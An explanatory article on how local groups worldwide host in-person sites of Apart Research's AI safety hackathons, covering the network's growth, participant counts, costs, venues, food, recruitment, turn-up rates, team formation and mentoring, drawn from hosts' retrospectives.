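# Local sites of Apart Research's AI safety hackathons: how groups around the world host them and what they achieve

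## What a local site is and how the network grew

Apart Research (Apart) is a nonprofit in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. It does its own research, mainly on manipulation by AI systems, and since 2022 it has run weekend hackathons that anyone can join. Small teams choose a problem, work on it for two or three days and hand in a short research report. Apart also calls these events sprints, and in the early years it called them Alignment Jams. People can take part online from home or at a site, a place where a local host brings participants together for the weekend. Hosts have used university rooms, coworking spaces, a library and a rented Airbnb house.

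### How a weekend works

A hackathon opens on Friday with a talk by a researcher and closes on Sunday, close to midnight at recent events. Apart and its event partners set the topic, which may be technical or about policy, and divide it into tracks. Participants work alone or in teams of up to five or six people. They don't need a background in AI safety, and they don't need to program for policy topics. They also don't have to stay all weekend. At the first hackathon, people worked for 17 hours on average, and a couple of them arrived on Saturday and spent only a few hours on their projects. Each team submits a PDF report, which had to be four to eight pages long at the June 2026 hackathon.

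Apart's judges then read the reports from all the sites, and from the people at home, as one pool. *Eight reports, one bar* (Schipper, 2026) describes the job from a judge's side. In September 2026, 971 people signed up for a sprint on AI incidents and sent in 234 entries. Schipper judged eight of them. Apart expected him to spend 20 to 30 minutes on each, including giving three scores from one to five (for potential impact, soundness of execution and clarity) and writing feedback for the team. Under Apart's public rubric, a three means solid work for a weekend, and no more than about 5 to 10 percent of projects should get a five on any one score.

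Schipper also checked whether his scoring had drifted. His average score for clarity rose from 2.50 on the first four reports to 3.25 on the last four, and after rereading, he decided he had been too harsh on two of the early ones. One judge's scores on eight reports are little evidence of how other judges score. Still, hosts cite their teams' rankings as evidence of what a site achieved, and those rankings deserve some caution when they depend on half an hour's reading.

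The prizes are modest. Teams could win up to $1,000 in November 2022, and Apart Research's *Agent Attribution Hackathon* (2026) offers $8,000 in cash across all its tracks. Apart also invites selected teams to continue developing their projects in its Studio and Fellowship programmes.

### Who does what

Apart supplies what all the sites can share: the topic, speakers, reading, starter code, online mentors, submission platform, judging and prizes. The host finds a room and food, recruits people nearby and helps them in person. In Budapest in March 2023, the hosts put people who came alone into groups, served meals and checked on the teams. Apart held online office hours on Saturday afternoon, and over dinner teams could send in their projects for a live review.

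Hosting a local site can take very little work. For its *AISSA x Apart* event in November 2025, AI Safety South Africa screened Apart's opening talk on Friday evening, then opened its space for five hours on both Saturday and Sunday, with lunch. Organizers in Santa Cruz, Bolivia, planned to stream the keynotes and mentoring sessions of Apart Research's *Apart Global South AI Safety Hackathon* (2026) into a shared workspace.

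Participants at a site enter the same competition as everyone else, so they usually have to register with both the host and Apart. Students at Durham AI Safety Initiative's *DAISI AI Security Hackathon* (2025) could win prizes only if they had registered with both.

In a comment on Apart Research's *Six-month support for a Program Manager*, a 2023 application on the funding website Manifund, Renan Araujo explained why a small organization would want this arrangement. He worked at Condor Camp, which looks for Brazilian university students who might go into AI safety. Condor Camp had considered running its own hackathon but could not spare the effort to write good questions, find speakers and mentors, and build the rest of the "intellectual infrastructure". Apart did that work, and Condor Camp ran a site on AI governance in spring 2023 for about 30 people. Araujo said the event helped some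 of the camp's alumni stay engaged with AI safety and "reactivated" one who had not been working on AI governance. That person led a team, received an honorary prize and later used the weekend's project to get into a research fellowship.

Araujo also thought the whole field saves effort, because mentors and judges can work once with the best projects from everywhere instead of repeating their work at each local event. He was less sure that the reports were any good, and he asked for someone more technical to look at them.

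Erin Robertson hosted three of the hackathons at the London EA Hub, an office for people in effective altruism (a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good). In her comment on the same application, she called them a perfect way to offer technical material without "loads of effort to mentor and guide the attendees". Both comments are endorsements on a fundraising page, and Araujo was explaining why he had given Apart $5,000, so hosts who had a bad weekend are unlikely to appear there. But Robertson and Araujo agree that they lacked content and expert time, and that Apart had both.

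The division is a default, and ambitious hosts do much more than their share. For the June 2026 hackathon, AI Safety México recruited its own 12 speakers, 12 judges and 6 mentors, and ran a three-hour practice hackathon on the first day.

### From three sites to seventeen

Apart's first hackathon, the *Black Box Investigations Research Hackathon*, began on 30 September 2022 and took place online in Gathertown, a virtual meeting space. The organizers reported in *Results from the language model hackathon* that 15 participants had submitted 7 projects, and they asked local and university AI safety groups to open in-person hubs. The next hackathon, Apart Research's *The Interpretability Hackathon*, ran from 11 to 13 November with sites in London, Aarhus and Tallinn, and drew 25 entries. The local sites therefore probably began in November 2022. Apart's Manifund application gives that month as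 the start of the hackathons themselves, which is about six weeks too late.

Apart advertised 12 locations for its governance hackathon of 24 to 26 March 2023 but listed 14, including Ho Chi Minh City, São Paulo, Paris and Stanford. A few of the 14 may have signed up only for another hackathon in April. Budapest also had a site but was not on the list, so nobody seems to have kept a strict count. By the middle of the year, Apart Research had held 13 hackathons with over 900 participants and 168 projects, at "over 69 events in more than 30 locations". An event here seems to mean one location's part of a hackathon, which gives about five events per hackathon and about 13 people per event.

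The next good count is from November 2025, when Apart and BlueDot Impact, an organization that trains people for work in AI safety, held a hackathon on defences against AI-enabled threats. Apart Research called it the biggest AI safety hackathon to date, with more than 1,000 participants and 15 local groups meeting in person. An event on AI and biosecurity followed in April 2026, again with regional sites. In *The AI × Biosecurity Research Hackathon*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Raldúa Veuthey and colleagues (2026) expected it to draw over 100 teams.

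Then, on 19 to 21 June 2026, Apart ran the Global South AI Safety Hackathon with groups in Latin America, Africa and Asia-Pacific. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organization, supported it. This one had 17 sites and produced 216 reports, and it gave the regions more say than usual. The Latin American hosts met beforehand and agreed on four shared tracks: AI security, technical AI safety, responsible AI and AI governance. Participants in Electric Sheep and Apart Research's *Global South AI Safety Hackathon* in Bengaluru likewise chose a regional track, and the organizers promised them judges from their own region. Apart also divided the six winning places by region. The host in Bogotá, in *Running the Bogota hub*, lists the projects from each city:

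| Region | Projects by site | Total | Winning places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin America | Bogotá 11, Mérida 9, Buenos Aires 7, São Paulo 6, Guadalajara 5, Santa Cruz 5, Florianópolis 2 | 45 | 3 |
| Asia-Pacific | New Delhi 21, Bengaluru 14, Ho Chi Minh City 11, Hanoi 5, Da Nang 1 | 52 | 2 |
| Africa | Cape Town 14, Johannesburg 9, Harare 4, Lusaka 4, Dodoma 1 | 32 | 1 |

In total, 129 of the 216 reports, or 60 percent, came from cities with a site. This figure is rough because, except in Bogotá, it relies on the location that each team typed into a form. A team that worked at home in New Delhi is still counted under New Delhi. The count can also miss projects. AI Safety México counted 19 from its two sites and three remote participants, while the table shows 14 for Mérida and Guadalajara.

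The most sites that Apart or a host has reported for one hackathon is 17, not many more than the 12 or 14 in March 2023. Participation has grown far more. Thirteen hackathons drew a total of 900 people up to mid-2023, while a single weekend in November 2025 drew over 1,000. Most of the growth has therefore probably happened online.

Public listings show few sites since June. Ω Labs' *Secret Loyalties Hackathon* (2026) was the Montréal site of a July event. Apart Research's *AI Collusion Research Sprint* (2026), in late October, had a hub at Collider in New York on the Saturday and Sunday. The most recent site was in Los Angeles on 6 to 8 November, at the offices of AE Studio, a partner in Apart Research's *Swarm Alignment Hackathon* (2026). It had its own round, with short presentations, an audience vote and a local prize pool of $4,000, equal to the total cash prizes for the global event.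 The next hackathon, on 11 to 13 December, is online only.

### What Apart's totals count

Apart has published several running totals, and they are hard to put side by side:

| Date | Participants | Hackathons or events | Projects or reports | Locations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2023 | 900+ | 13 hackathons, 69 events | 168 | 30+ |
| November 2025 | 5,000+ | 45 hackathons | 485 | not given |
| Early 2026 | 6,000+ | 55 events | not given | 200+ |
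| October 2026 | 8,700+ | 50+ sprints | 1,700+ | not given |

Apart Research published the early 2026 figures on Meetup, a website for local events, and those in the last row on its own *About* page. The 2026 figure of 55 events is lower than the 2023 figure of 69, so "event" must have changed its meaning from a weekend at one site to a whole hackathon.

"Participant" is also ambiguous. Teams have at most six people, so 485 reports can have had no more than 2,910 authors. If the two figures for November 2025 cover the same hackathons, at least 2,000 of the 5,000 participants submitted nothing. Some surely came and gave up, while others may only have filled in the sign-up form. The number of projects then more than tripled in eleven months. This is possible now that a single hackathon brings in over 200 projects, but Apart may also have started to count differently.

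Apart does not define "location" either. Its largest event had 17 sites, so 200 different cities with a physical site would be surprising. Apart may be counting a site again each time it hosts, in which case four or five sites per hackathon would be enough to reach the figure. Or it may be counting the places people enter when they register, since it asks everyone for a location, including those at home. Without a definition, the counts for single events are better evidence of how many sites there are.

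### Who hosts

Some hosts are student groups, like the one at Durham University in England, which admitted only the university's students and gave them pizza. Fulbright University Vietnam had a site in March 2023. Other hosts are AI safety groups for a city or country, like those in Budapest and South Africa, or AnToàn.AI (AI Safety Vietnam), which announced the Hanoi site in *Global South AIS Hackathon*. In New Delhi, Secure AI Futures Lab's *Global South AI Safety Hackathon* (2026) met at IIT Delhi, an engineering university.

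Some hosts have a space all year round. Trajectory Labs, a coworking space in Toronto, provided workspace, coffee and tea, but no meals, for its *Apart Research Hackathon* (2025) and its *Apart x Martian Mechanistic Router Interpretability Hackathon*. Ω Labs, a community space in Montréal, relies on its members' contributions.

Sites like these tend to be small. Luma, the website where many hosts take registrations, lists 14 people who "went" to the Durham site, 13 to the South African site in the same month and 15 to the second Toronto event. These counts may include people who registered but didn't attend.

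Partner organizations host larger sites. BlueDot Impact planned for more than 70 people at its *def/acc hackathon* (2025) in London, with all meals and a fireside chat, and co-hosted a second large site in San Francisco. Apart Research sometimes hosts too. It held *The Technical AI Governance Challenge* in Berkeley with two partners in early 2026, and Luma lists 40 people for that event.

Some hosts are individuals. Diego Oliver hosted the site in Santa Cruz. Liseli Akayombokwa held Apart Research's *Global South AI Safety Hackathon Lusaka* (2026) in a library, with nine people on the guest list. The host in Bogotá was a political scientist with a full-time job who had never been to a hackathon and started organizing six weeks before the event.

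## Arranging money, a venue and support from Apart

One person did most of the work of setting up the site in Bogotá, which took six weeks. AI Safety México, Montalvo and colleagues report in *Running two AI Safety hackathon hubs in Mexico* (2026) that six organizers spent about three months preparing sites in Mérida and Guadalajara for the same hackathon. A new host should probably plan for between six weeks and three months of preparation, and start by writing to Apart.

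### Signing up

In the early years, hosts signed up by clicking a button. Apart's posts *Join the interpretability research hackathon* (2022) and *Join the AI governance and interpretability hackathons* (2023) both had the button and a link to Apart's requirements for hosts, but neither post lists them. The posts show roughly how much notice Apart wanted. In 2022, Apart warned new hosts that two weeks might be too short and pointed them to a hackathon planned for mid-December. In March 2023, it invited them to join one three weeks away.

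Would-be hosts can now email Apart's sprints team. Apart also sometimes invites groups to host, as it did when it invited AI Safety México to host in June 2026. Alongside its volunteer locations, Apart has an "official chapter network". It mentioned the network in a comment on *College technical AI safety hackathon retrospective*, a post by Georgia Tech's AI safety student group, but didn't explain there what a chapter gets that a volunteer host doesn't.

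Before announcing anything, a host should ask Apart what it will pay for, whether it pays in advance, and whether teams will get computing credits. The answers have changed over the years and can differ between sites at the same hackathon.

### Who pays for a site

The host in Budapest once had $75 per person to spend, apparently through virtual payment cards that Apart issued. That was enough to order restaurant food all weekend. The host later added that Apart no longer offered the cards and instead recommended that organizers apply for funding themselves. The host took this to mean that groups should include hackathons in their general budget when applying to a funder such as Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work.

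Apart's 2023 budget is consistent with the update. Apart asked for $50,000 to run five hackathons: $35,000 for a manager, $10,000 for prizes and $5,000 for everything else, including marketing, software and travel. That $5,000 comes to $1,000 per hackathon, which would have covered 13 people at $75 each.

By June 2026 Apart was paying again, at least in Bogotá, where it covered about $3,030 of the site's costs and the local group, AI Safety Colombia, added about $400. Apart's share was about $76 for each of the roughly 40 places, almost exactly the old Budapest rate, though this may be a coincidence. AI Safety México doesn't report who paid for its two sites.

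This money may not be available for an ordinary hackathon. Schmidt Sciences supported the June event, whose purpose was to build up local groups, so Apart had the means and a reason to pay for sites. Other hosts have managed without much help by keeping their costs low, mostly by finding a free room and serving less food.

### Finding a venue

The Budapest host advises getting a free university room and booking it early, because weekend bookings are difficult. But hosts have to choose a room before they know how many people will come. The Budapest host preferred one slightly too large, since some teams talk constantly and others want quiet, and liked to have a second room for the loudest or most motivated team.

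Hosts can also get free rooms from outside their own university. The Mexican organizers used university and government partnerships for both sites. They got the Guadalajara venue, a state innovation centre, through people they had met while recruiting judges and speakers, which is a good reason to start recruiting judges before looking for a venue. The Budapest host had the idea of asking youth organizations for a room, while the AI safety group paid for food and Apart supplied the mentors.

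A host who borrows a room also has to accept the owner's hours. In New Delhi, Secure AI Futures Lab announced its site at IIT Delhi for the Saturday only, from 10 in the morning. Coworking spaces can limit hours too. AI Safety South Africa's November 2025 sessions at Innovation City, a coworking space in Cape Town, closed at 3 pm on both weekend days, and the group announced the same closing time for January 2026 at another coworking space in the city. In Toronto, participants had to pass an office building's security desk, and Trajectory Labs warned them that they might need to show their registration on a phone.

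Closing early matters more at a hackathon than at most events. In its comment on the Georgia Tech post, Apart wrote that teams often have no working code or even a settled idea on Sunday morning, but then submit a very good project by the deadline. If a site closes on Sunday afternoon, participants have to leave before the most productive hours.

In *Running the Bogotá hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety Hackathon*, Gelves (2026) recommends renting a house rather than a conference room because people can stay all night, sleep there and use the kitchen. Twelve people in Bogotá stayed until 5 am to finish their reports. The house cost $528 for three nights and also accommodated participants from other cities. Most of the nine people who answered a survey about the site said the venue was part of why the weekend worked.

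But a house isn't equipped for 33 people with laptops, so Gelves spent another $411 on furniture, audiovisual equipment, power, materials and signs, which brought the venue's total cost to $939. The internet was still unreliable, and participants had to use their own mobile data. The Budapest host suggests renting a portable Wi-Fi hotspot if the connection is weak. A hotspot is cheap to rent, but somebody has to test the connection beforehand to know whether one is needed. In Budapest, a small Bluetooth speaker was too quiet for one of the larger groups, and the host's laptop once failed to connect to it.

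Guilherme Mazetto and Apart Research chose a hostel for the site in Florianópolis, Brazil, where participants could sleep in a chalet, suite or shared room. A hostel offers much the same freedom as a house and already has beds and tables. It suits people willing to go away for a weekend, so it may exclude some students and parents.

A free university room seems the safest choice for a first site, provided the host can keep it open on Sunday evening. Attendance is hard to predict, and a host who has paid for a venue loses money if few people come. Luma listed 13 people for the Cape Town site in November 2025 and two in January.

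### Planning the food

Apart has no single standard for food. In 2022 it advertised a free dinner on the Friday. The Cape Town site served lunches, while the Toronto one had only coffee and tea. For a San Francisco site in May 2025, Michael Bang and six co-hosts provided snacks but told people to bring their own meals. Gelves, by contrast, bought seven full meals.

The host should state the food arrangements on the event page. People can manage without a free lunch if they know in advance, but a team that leaves to look for food at 2 pm may not come back.

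The host in Budapest served only vegan food and had trouble with restaurant opening hours. Participants could arrive at 9 am, but some vegan restaurants opened at 10 and delivered at 11, so Subway, which opened earlier, became the safe choice. Another order was more than an hour late and the host had to collect it, but could leave only because a second organizer was there to stay with the teams. For later events, the host planned to buy pastries from a bakery and make sandwiches and wraps for dinner. Hosts can also reduce leftovers by ordering for the number of people likely to remain on Sunday. Gelves prepaid for 40 and had food left over.

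### Registration and computing credits

Most sites have their own registration page in addition to Apart's form, usually on Luma, where the host can see how many people to expect in person. Hosts can also approve each person there and show the address only to those approved.

Having to fill in two forms confuses people, and the wording can make it worse. AnToàn.AI told people to register on Luma to attend the Hanoi site in person, and said they could register with Apart to take part remotely. A reader could easily conclude that one form was enough. Trajectory Labs told everyone, under a heading in capital letters, to register with Apart and choose Toronto as their location, so that Apart could connect them with the local team. It also recommended registering a week early, in time for Apart's online brainstorming sessions, so that people could arrive with an idea and teammates. Gelves built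 a separate website for the whole process.

It is less clear what teams can expect in computing credits, which are prepaid allowances for renting processors or using AI models. Technical teams can need these badly. In November 2025, Apart Research wrote that each hackathon team receives $400 in free computing from Apart's partners, and it advertised the same amount for its January 2026 event in Berkeley.

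Sites of the Global South hackathon were less consistent in offering credits. AnToàn.AI promised them for Hanoi in *Global South AIS Hackathon* and for Ho Chi Minh City on a matching page, without naming an amount. The hosts in Da Nang also promised credits. AI Safety South Africa published almost the same list of benefits for Cape Town and Johannesburg but left out the credits. Gelves reports that the Bogotá site "secured no API or compute credits", so participants paid for their own processors.

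Gelves gives no reason. The phrase and the differences between the pages suggest that hosts had to obtain credits themselves, or at least ask for them. Since the credits come from partners, Apart may also have had a computing sponsor for some hackathons but not for this one. Either way, a host shouldn't promise credits just because Apart offered them at an earlier event. Hosts can also look for their own sponsors. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, supported the practice hackathon in Mexico.

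### What Bogotá and Mexico spent

Gelves's budget is unusually complete. The dollar amounts are approximate, and the last column divides them by the 33 people who came on Friday:

| Bogotá, June 2026 | Cost | Per person |
|---|---|---|
| Seven meals and snacks | $1,594 | $48 |
| House for three nights | $528 | $16 |
| Furniture, equipment, power, materials, signs | $411 | $12 |
| AI tools for organizing the event | $329 | $10 |
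| Travel for participants from other cities | $306 | $9 |
| LinkedIn advertisements | $177 | $5 |
| Local transport, currency conversion, other | $84 | $3 |
| Total | about $3,430 | $104 |

The site produced 11 reports, at about $310 each.

The two Mexican sites together cost 38,728 pesos, or roughly $2,300. AI Safety México puts this at about $35 for each of the 65 participants. Three of them took part online and presumably ate at home, so the cost per person at a site was closer to $37. The total comes to about $120 for each of the 19 reports.

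Free venues explain only some of the gap. Without the house and its equipment, Bogotá would still have cost $75 per person. Without the travel support, AI tools and advertising as well, it would have cost about $51, nearly all of it for food. Bogotá's meals alone cost more per person than everything in Mexico. AI Safety México says it spent mainly on food and logistics but doesn't itemize its spending, so it's impossible to tell whether it served fewer meals, found cheaper ones or had some donated.

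The larger omission in both budgets is labour. Gelves organized the Bogotá site on nights and weekends and lists the time as unpaid. AI Safety México relied on volunteers throughout and held weekly team meetings. Neither reports the hours. If Gelves worked 15 hours a week for six weeks, those 90 hours would add $900 even at $10 an hour, more than a quarter of the site's budget. The speakers, mentors and local judges also worked for free or were paid by somebody else, and the universities in Mexico gave up rooms they could have used for something else.

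These figures therefore cover the cash needed to add a site to a hackathon that Apart is already running.

### What Apart spends

In November 2025, Apart estimated that about $12,500 in donations would launch a hackathon for more than 300 people, or at most $42 per person. Adding this to Bogotá's $104 would not give a useful estimate of the total cost per participant at a site.

Apart's estimate leaves out some of a hackathon's costs. At its event that same month, sponsors paid for over $20,000 in prizes, more than the entire $12,500. The estimate may also include some support for sites, in which case adding Bogotá's budget would count that money twice. Apart doesn't say whether its 300 people are sign-ups or participants, whereas Gelves counted people in the house. Apart's figures also vary. Earlier in 2025, it told donors that $50,000 would pay for three hackathons, or nearly $17,000 each,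 and that $200 would pay for three participants, or $67 each.

The estimates show why Apart might prefer to grow online. Apart says that a hackathon can take two or three times as many people for little extra money. This is plausible for people at home, who need only a link and someone to judge their project, but each extra person at a site also needs a seat and usually lunch.

### How secure Apart's support is

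Apart nearly ran out of money in 2025. It announced that its funding would expire in June and asked for $954,800 to cover the next 12 months. According to *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding*, a question on the Effective Altruism Forum, Apart had 21 days left to raise it. Staff made up 73 percent of the budget, which had no line for food or rooms at local sites.

In its answer, Apart Research said that the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker it had counted on, had turned it down because the fund was itself short of money. Apart had also expanded expecting its income to keep growing as it had from 2022 to 2024. Grants for particular research projects were fairly easy to get, it wrote, but money for building a community came mostly from three funders. Local sites need community-building money, because a grant for research on manipulative chatbots, for example, can't be spent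 on food for a hackathon in Budapest.

The campaign had raised $619,921 by July 2025, about 65 percent of the goal, according to Longterm Wiki's *Apart Research* (2026), which took the figure from Apart's donation page. This was more than the $477,400 Apart had said it needed to keep going until the end of the year. Apart's chief executive, Esben Kran, became chairman and stayed on as interim chief executive while the board looked for a successor. Apart also announced a reorganization and plans for more frequent hackathons. By November it had about four full-time staff, half the number in the campaign budget, and was running its largest hackathon yet.

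The hackathons continued through a bad year, so a host can reasonably expect Apart to keep providing the topic, judges and platform. Money for a site is less certain. Apart found money for Bogotá when Schmidt Sciences was supporting the event, but the 2023 and 2025 budgets included nothing for sites. If a host can't get a written commitment, it is safer to plan a weekend that the local group can afford by itself, even if that means borrowing a room and not providing dinner.

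## Recruiting participants and running the weekend

A host has to decide early who the site is for, because that affects where to advertise and how much teaching participants will need. The hosts in Budapest and Mexico opened their sites to newcomers, while for Bogotá, Gelves selected people who already had a problem they wanted to work on.

### Open or selective admission

The Budapest host wanted to reach students who knew nothing about AI safety. The host thinks most of a hackathon's benefit comes from the few people who get excited and study the subject afterwards, so it's fine if their first project is naive. People who don't know the group may hesitate to give up a weekend, and the host guessed that they worry about what they would do there for more than 40 hours. The host therefore recommends putting a detailed schedule in the sign-up form, even if nobody follows it closely.

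AI Safety México and colleagues also aimed their event at beginners and began preparing months ahead. They mapped existing AI safety work in Mexico, found that most of it was in security and governance, and ran introductory talks to put future participants in touch with people in the field. Most participants came from two partner universities, one in Yucatán and one in Guadalajara. The organizers ran the event mainly in Spanish, with full support in English, and believe this removed a barrier. They also say the talks "clearly improved" participants' proposals, although they had no comparison group that went without the talks.

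Student organizations can also help with recruiting. In *Chilean AIS Hackathon Retrospective*, Covarrubias, Solar and Weibel (2023) describe an event they organized at UC Chile, a university in Santiago, with some help from Apart. They called it a "Thinkathon" to appeal to a broad audience, and two student governments helped advertise it. Forty people came in person during the summer vacation, and about 54 percent of the participants had not yet started their first year.

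Organizers might select participants because places and mentors are limited, and because people who arrive with an idea can start work sooner. Gelves had 179 applicants for about 40 places. He asked each applicant which specific problem they wanted to work on and how they would begin. The answer only had to be concrete and feasible for a weekend. He also gave priority to people who had already engaged with AI safety.

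Gelves later wrote that this question predicts the quality of a project better than credentials do. He gives no figures, and nobody knows what the rejected applicants would have produced. Even with selection, most of those who came had never done AI safety research. Of the 33 people who came on Friday, 25 submitted a report. But the 65 participants in Mexico formed about 19 teams and submitted 19 reports, so open admission doesn't seem to have led many teams to give up.

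Georgia Tech's student group has moved towards recruiting more selectively. In *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, Yixiong and Parv write that hackathons take a lot of effort and seem most promising for specialized audiences, such as machine learning PhD students. They find graduate students more qualified and reliable than undergraduates. They would still recruit first-year students, who are often undecided about their careers and can help run the group for several years, but through an introductory course that takes less effort to run.

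At the June 2026 hackathon, registration was open in Bengaluru and in Lusaka, where Apart Research and the local host invited "creatives" and "curious minds" as well as developers. Hosts in Cape Town, Johannesburg and Hanoi required approval for each registration, though perhaps only to avoid overfilling the room.

### Finding people

Gelves is the only one of these hosts to report what each way of advertising brought in, and he does so only partly. He used AI agents to build a website in Spanish and English, find the WhatsApp groups of Colombia's technology and AI communities, and draft a message for each group. He also sent automated but personalized emails to about 50 professors. Together with LinkedIn posts, these efforts brought over 3,000 people to the website. If all 179 applicants came through it, about 6 percent of visitors applied. Gelves also spent $180 on LinkedIn advertisements,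 which got 10,000 views and brought in one application.

Gelves thinks the judges and speakers made the biggest difference. They came from organizations such as OpenAI, Google and UNESCO, and almost all were Colombian or lived in Colombia. One advertised guest, a congressman who had co-written a bill on autonomous weapons, may have attracted applicants even though he later cancelled. Gelves advises hosts to recruit judges and speakers before they start advertising. This seems sensible, but he used the guests' names and the direct messages together, so he can't separate their effects.

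Georgia Tech's group got the best results for its introductory course from mailing lists for particular degrees and subjects, followed by digital displays on campus and word of mouth. In Cape Town, AI Safety South Africa offered 500 rand to anyone who referred a friend who then finished among the top three participants in Africa. The offer costs nothing unless a referred friend places that high, but such a distant reward may not persuade many people to ask their friends.

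### How many people will come

About half of the people who sign up for a free hackathon don't come:

| Site | Base | Came | Turn-up rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budapest, first hackathon | about 13 sign-ups | about 10 | 77% |
| Budapest, second hackathon | about 45 applications | about half | 50% |
| Mérida and Guadalajara | 106 registrations | 65, including 3 online | 61% |
| Bogotá | about 60 acceptances | 33 | 55% |

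Apart has had the same experience. At its first hackathon, which had one physical site, 15 of the 29 people who signed up took part, although Apart had asked people to sign up only if they expected to come. Six weeks later, according to *Results from the interpretability hackathon*, 147 people signed up and about 70 submitted something. The problem isn't specific to AI safety. Major League Hacking (MLH), a student hackathon organization, puts the usual drop-off at free hackathons at about 50 percent in its guide *Marketing Goals & Timelines*, and advises hosts to aim for twice as many registrations as they want participants.

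Selecting people didn't clearly make them more likely to turn up. Bogotá's turn-up rate was lower than Mexico's, even though it was measured among people Gelves had chosen. A national election on the Sunday probably explains some of the difference.

Gelves recommends accepting about 50 percent more people than there are places. He did this in Bogotá, where 55 percent of those accepted came and seven of the 40 places stayed empty. Accepting 50 percent more fills every place only if two-thirds of those accepted come. At Bogotá's attendance rate, an organizer would have to accept about 73 people to fill 40 places, or 83 percent more than the number of places. At the 50 percent rate of Budapest's second hackathon, the organizer would have to accept 80.

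But accepting 73 people at once is risky. If they had turned up at the rate of Budapest's first hackathon, Gelves would have had 56 people in a house for 40. It would be safer to accept 60, ask them to confirm, and fill the gaps from a waiting list. Bogotá had about 119 other applicants for such a list.

When the Budapest host asked people early on to confirm that they would attend, many confirmed and then didn't come. The host now recommends writing on the Wednesday before a Friday start and asking for an answer by Thursday afternoon or evening. This leaves little time to invite replacements, so people on the waiting list need to know beforehand that they may get a late invitation.

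Attendance also falls during the weekend. About 7 of the 10 people at Budapest's first hackathon stayed for most of it. In Bogotá, 24 of the original 33 participants were still working on Sunday, and those 24 were 40 percent of the people accepted. Apart doesn't treat this as a failure, and in *Join the AI governance and interpretability hackathons* it encouraged people with only a few hours free to take part. A host who needs full teams on Sunday should say so when accepting people.

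### The opening talk

Apart's 2023 schedule allowed an hour and a half on Friday evening for the introduction, the keynote and finding teammates. In Bogotá, after an exhausting week, Gelves delegated the opening remarks to an early-career volunteer and didn't review the material. The volunteer's introduction and AI-generated talk on governance were poorly received, as was a recorded introduction to technical AI safety. Gelves took over for the rest of the evening. He thinks the opening may have contributed to lower attendance on the following days.

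A host can avoid most of this by reading the slides beforehand and finding a live speaker. Keeping the opening short also helps. Participants at Georgia Tech complained that talks and workshops took time away from their projects, so the group recommends holding these sessions before project work begins. Gelves scheduled Bogotá's later talks around lunch for the same reason.

The Budapest host found that participants forgot about Apart's reading and starter code after hearing about them on Friday, and suggests reminding everyone straight after the talk. For complete beginners, the host recommends a few of Robert Miles's introductory videos on AI safety, or short posts from online forums, before any scientific papers.

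### Forming teams

Gelves never published a list of who was coming or what they wanted to build, though every applicant had described a project. This made team formation on Friday confusing, and one of the strongest participants dropped out, partly because he couldn't tell whom he might want to work with. Next time, Gelves plans to put up a public board of participants and projects before the first day.

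Esben Kran, then Apart's chief executive, gave similar advice in a comment on the Georgia Tech post. Apart had tried several ways of matching people who came alone, and the best was to have them brainstorm before the hackathon, share their ideas and form teams online. He found that matching people by idea worked better than by background.

For newcomers, though, background can matter a great deal. The Budapest host saw that experienced members may not notice when the least knowledgeable person in their team is lost, so the host's sign-up form asks what kind of team people would like. Some want to be with other beginners, while others ask for experienced teammates and expect to learn from them. Ideally, each team also has one member who is at least moderately familiar with AI safety and good with people, because the other common problem is a member who dominates the discussion. The host suggests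 checking more often on teams that seem unhappy and talking to their members one at a time.

A host can combine the two approaches by grouping people by idea and then moving anyone who would be far behind the rest of the team.

### Choosing a question

Beginners tend to choose questions that are too hard. In Chile, the organizers offered six problems, two of which came from a research prize competition. One was how to stop an AI system from learning a different goal from the one its developers intended, and the other was how to build a system that doesn't resist being switched off. About 77 percent of the teams, whatever their experience, started with one of these two and quickly got stuck. Few seem to have switched, since 9 of the 13 final entries were still about these problems. Two teams ran experiments on honesty in language models, one of the easier problems, and came first and third.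 Covarrubias and colleagues concluded that they should have marked the difficulty more clearly and told beginners to aim for a small step forward.

Many participants in Mexico had a different misunderstanding. They arrived with what AI Safety México calls an "industry MVP mindset" and expected to build a minimum viable product, the simplest version of something a company could launch. An Apart hackathon requires a research report, so a working app that doesn't address a research question is a poor entry. The organizers noticed this during the practice hackathon on the first day, when mentors still had time to redirect the teams.

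Hosts without time for a rehearsal can set small milestones. The Budapest host suggests that a team first read the starting materials and list three to five ideas, then pick one, write a short proposal and present it to the organizers or the other teams. The proposal would probably show if a team was planning a product without a research question.

Kran's remedies are good starter code, a clear report template and well-written judging criteria, which participants use to decide what to work on. In his view, ideal starter code lets someone copy it, type two commands and have a project worth submitting. Apart has rarely seen anyone hand in the template unchanged. Apart normally prepares these materials, so the host mainly has to make sure that teams open them on Friday.

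### Check-ins and mentors

A host with no technical background can rely on Apart's mentors to answer participants' questions on the chat platform Discord, but newcomers don't ask them. The Budapest host recommends visiting each team about twice a day, and again over lunch, to ask how the project is going and how people are feeling. Often the host can answer a team's question or suggest the right reading. If not, the host can help the team put the problem into words and post it on Discord.

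In-person mentors are harder to arrange. In Bogotá, the in-person mentors were strong on governance, but the best technical mentors were available only online. Technical teams told Gelves that they needed more help in person. He explains that Colombia has few technical AI safety experts and most live abroad, so better planning might not have solved the problem. Remote mentors can still be useful. In Chile, all the mentors worked remotely, and participants rated them highly. Perhaps the best compromise is to give each online mentor fixed times with particular teams and have the host start the call.

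The Mexican organizers report active mentoring all weekend, with six mentors for about 19 teams. They think it kept teams improving their research questions when they might have settled for a demo. Bogotá also had expert mentors throughout the weekend, though Gelves believed it was the only site that did.

Check-ins miss people who are working away from the site. AI Safety South Africa planned to open its Cape Town site for a total of twelve and a half hours during a March 2026 hackathon, including the Friday evening. Teams would have to do much of their work elsewhere, so the host would need another way to reach them after closing time.

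### Saturday's presentations and Sunday's losses

The Budapest host suggests a "half-time show" on Saturday, in which teams present their progress and their plans for the remaining time. This gives them a reason to have something ready and lets them hear about each other's work. It should be optional, since a team in the middle of an experiment may not want to stop.

Hosts can also use Saturday to find out who will come on Sunday. In Budapest, one member of a team sometimes arrived early while the others came much later or not at all, and the host once ordered food just before several people left. The host now advises asking people every evening when they plan to arrive the next day, and again in the afternoon how long they will stay. Asking would not have helped in Bogotá, because Gelves had already paid for every meal. It would be worth paying slightly more for a caterer who accepts final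 numbers the evening before.

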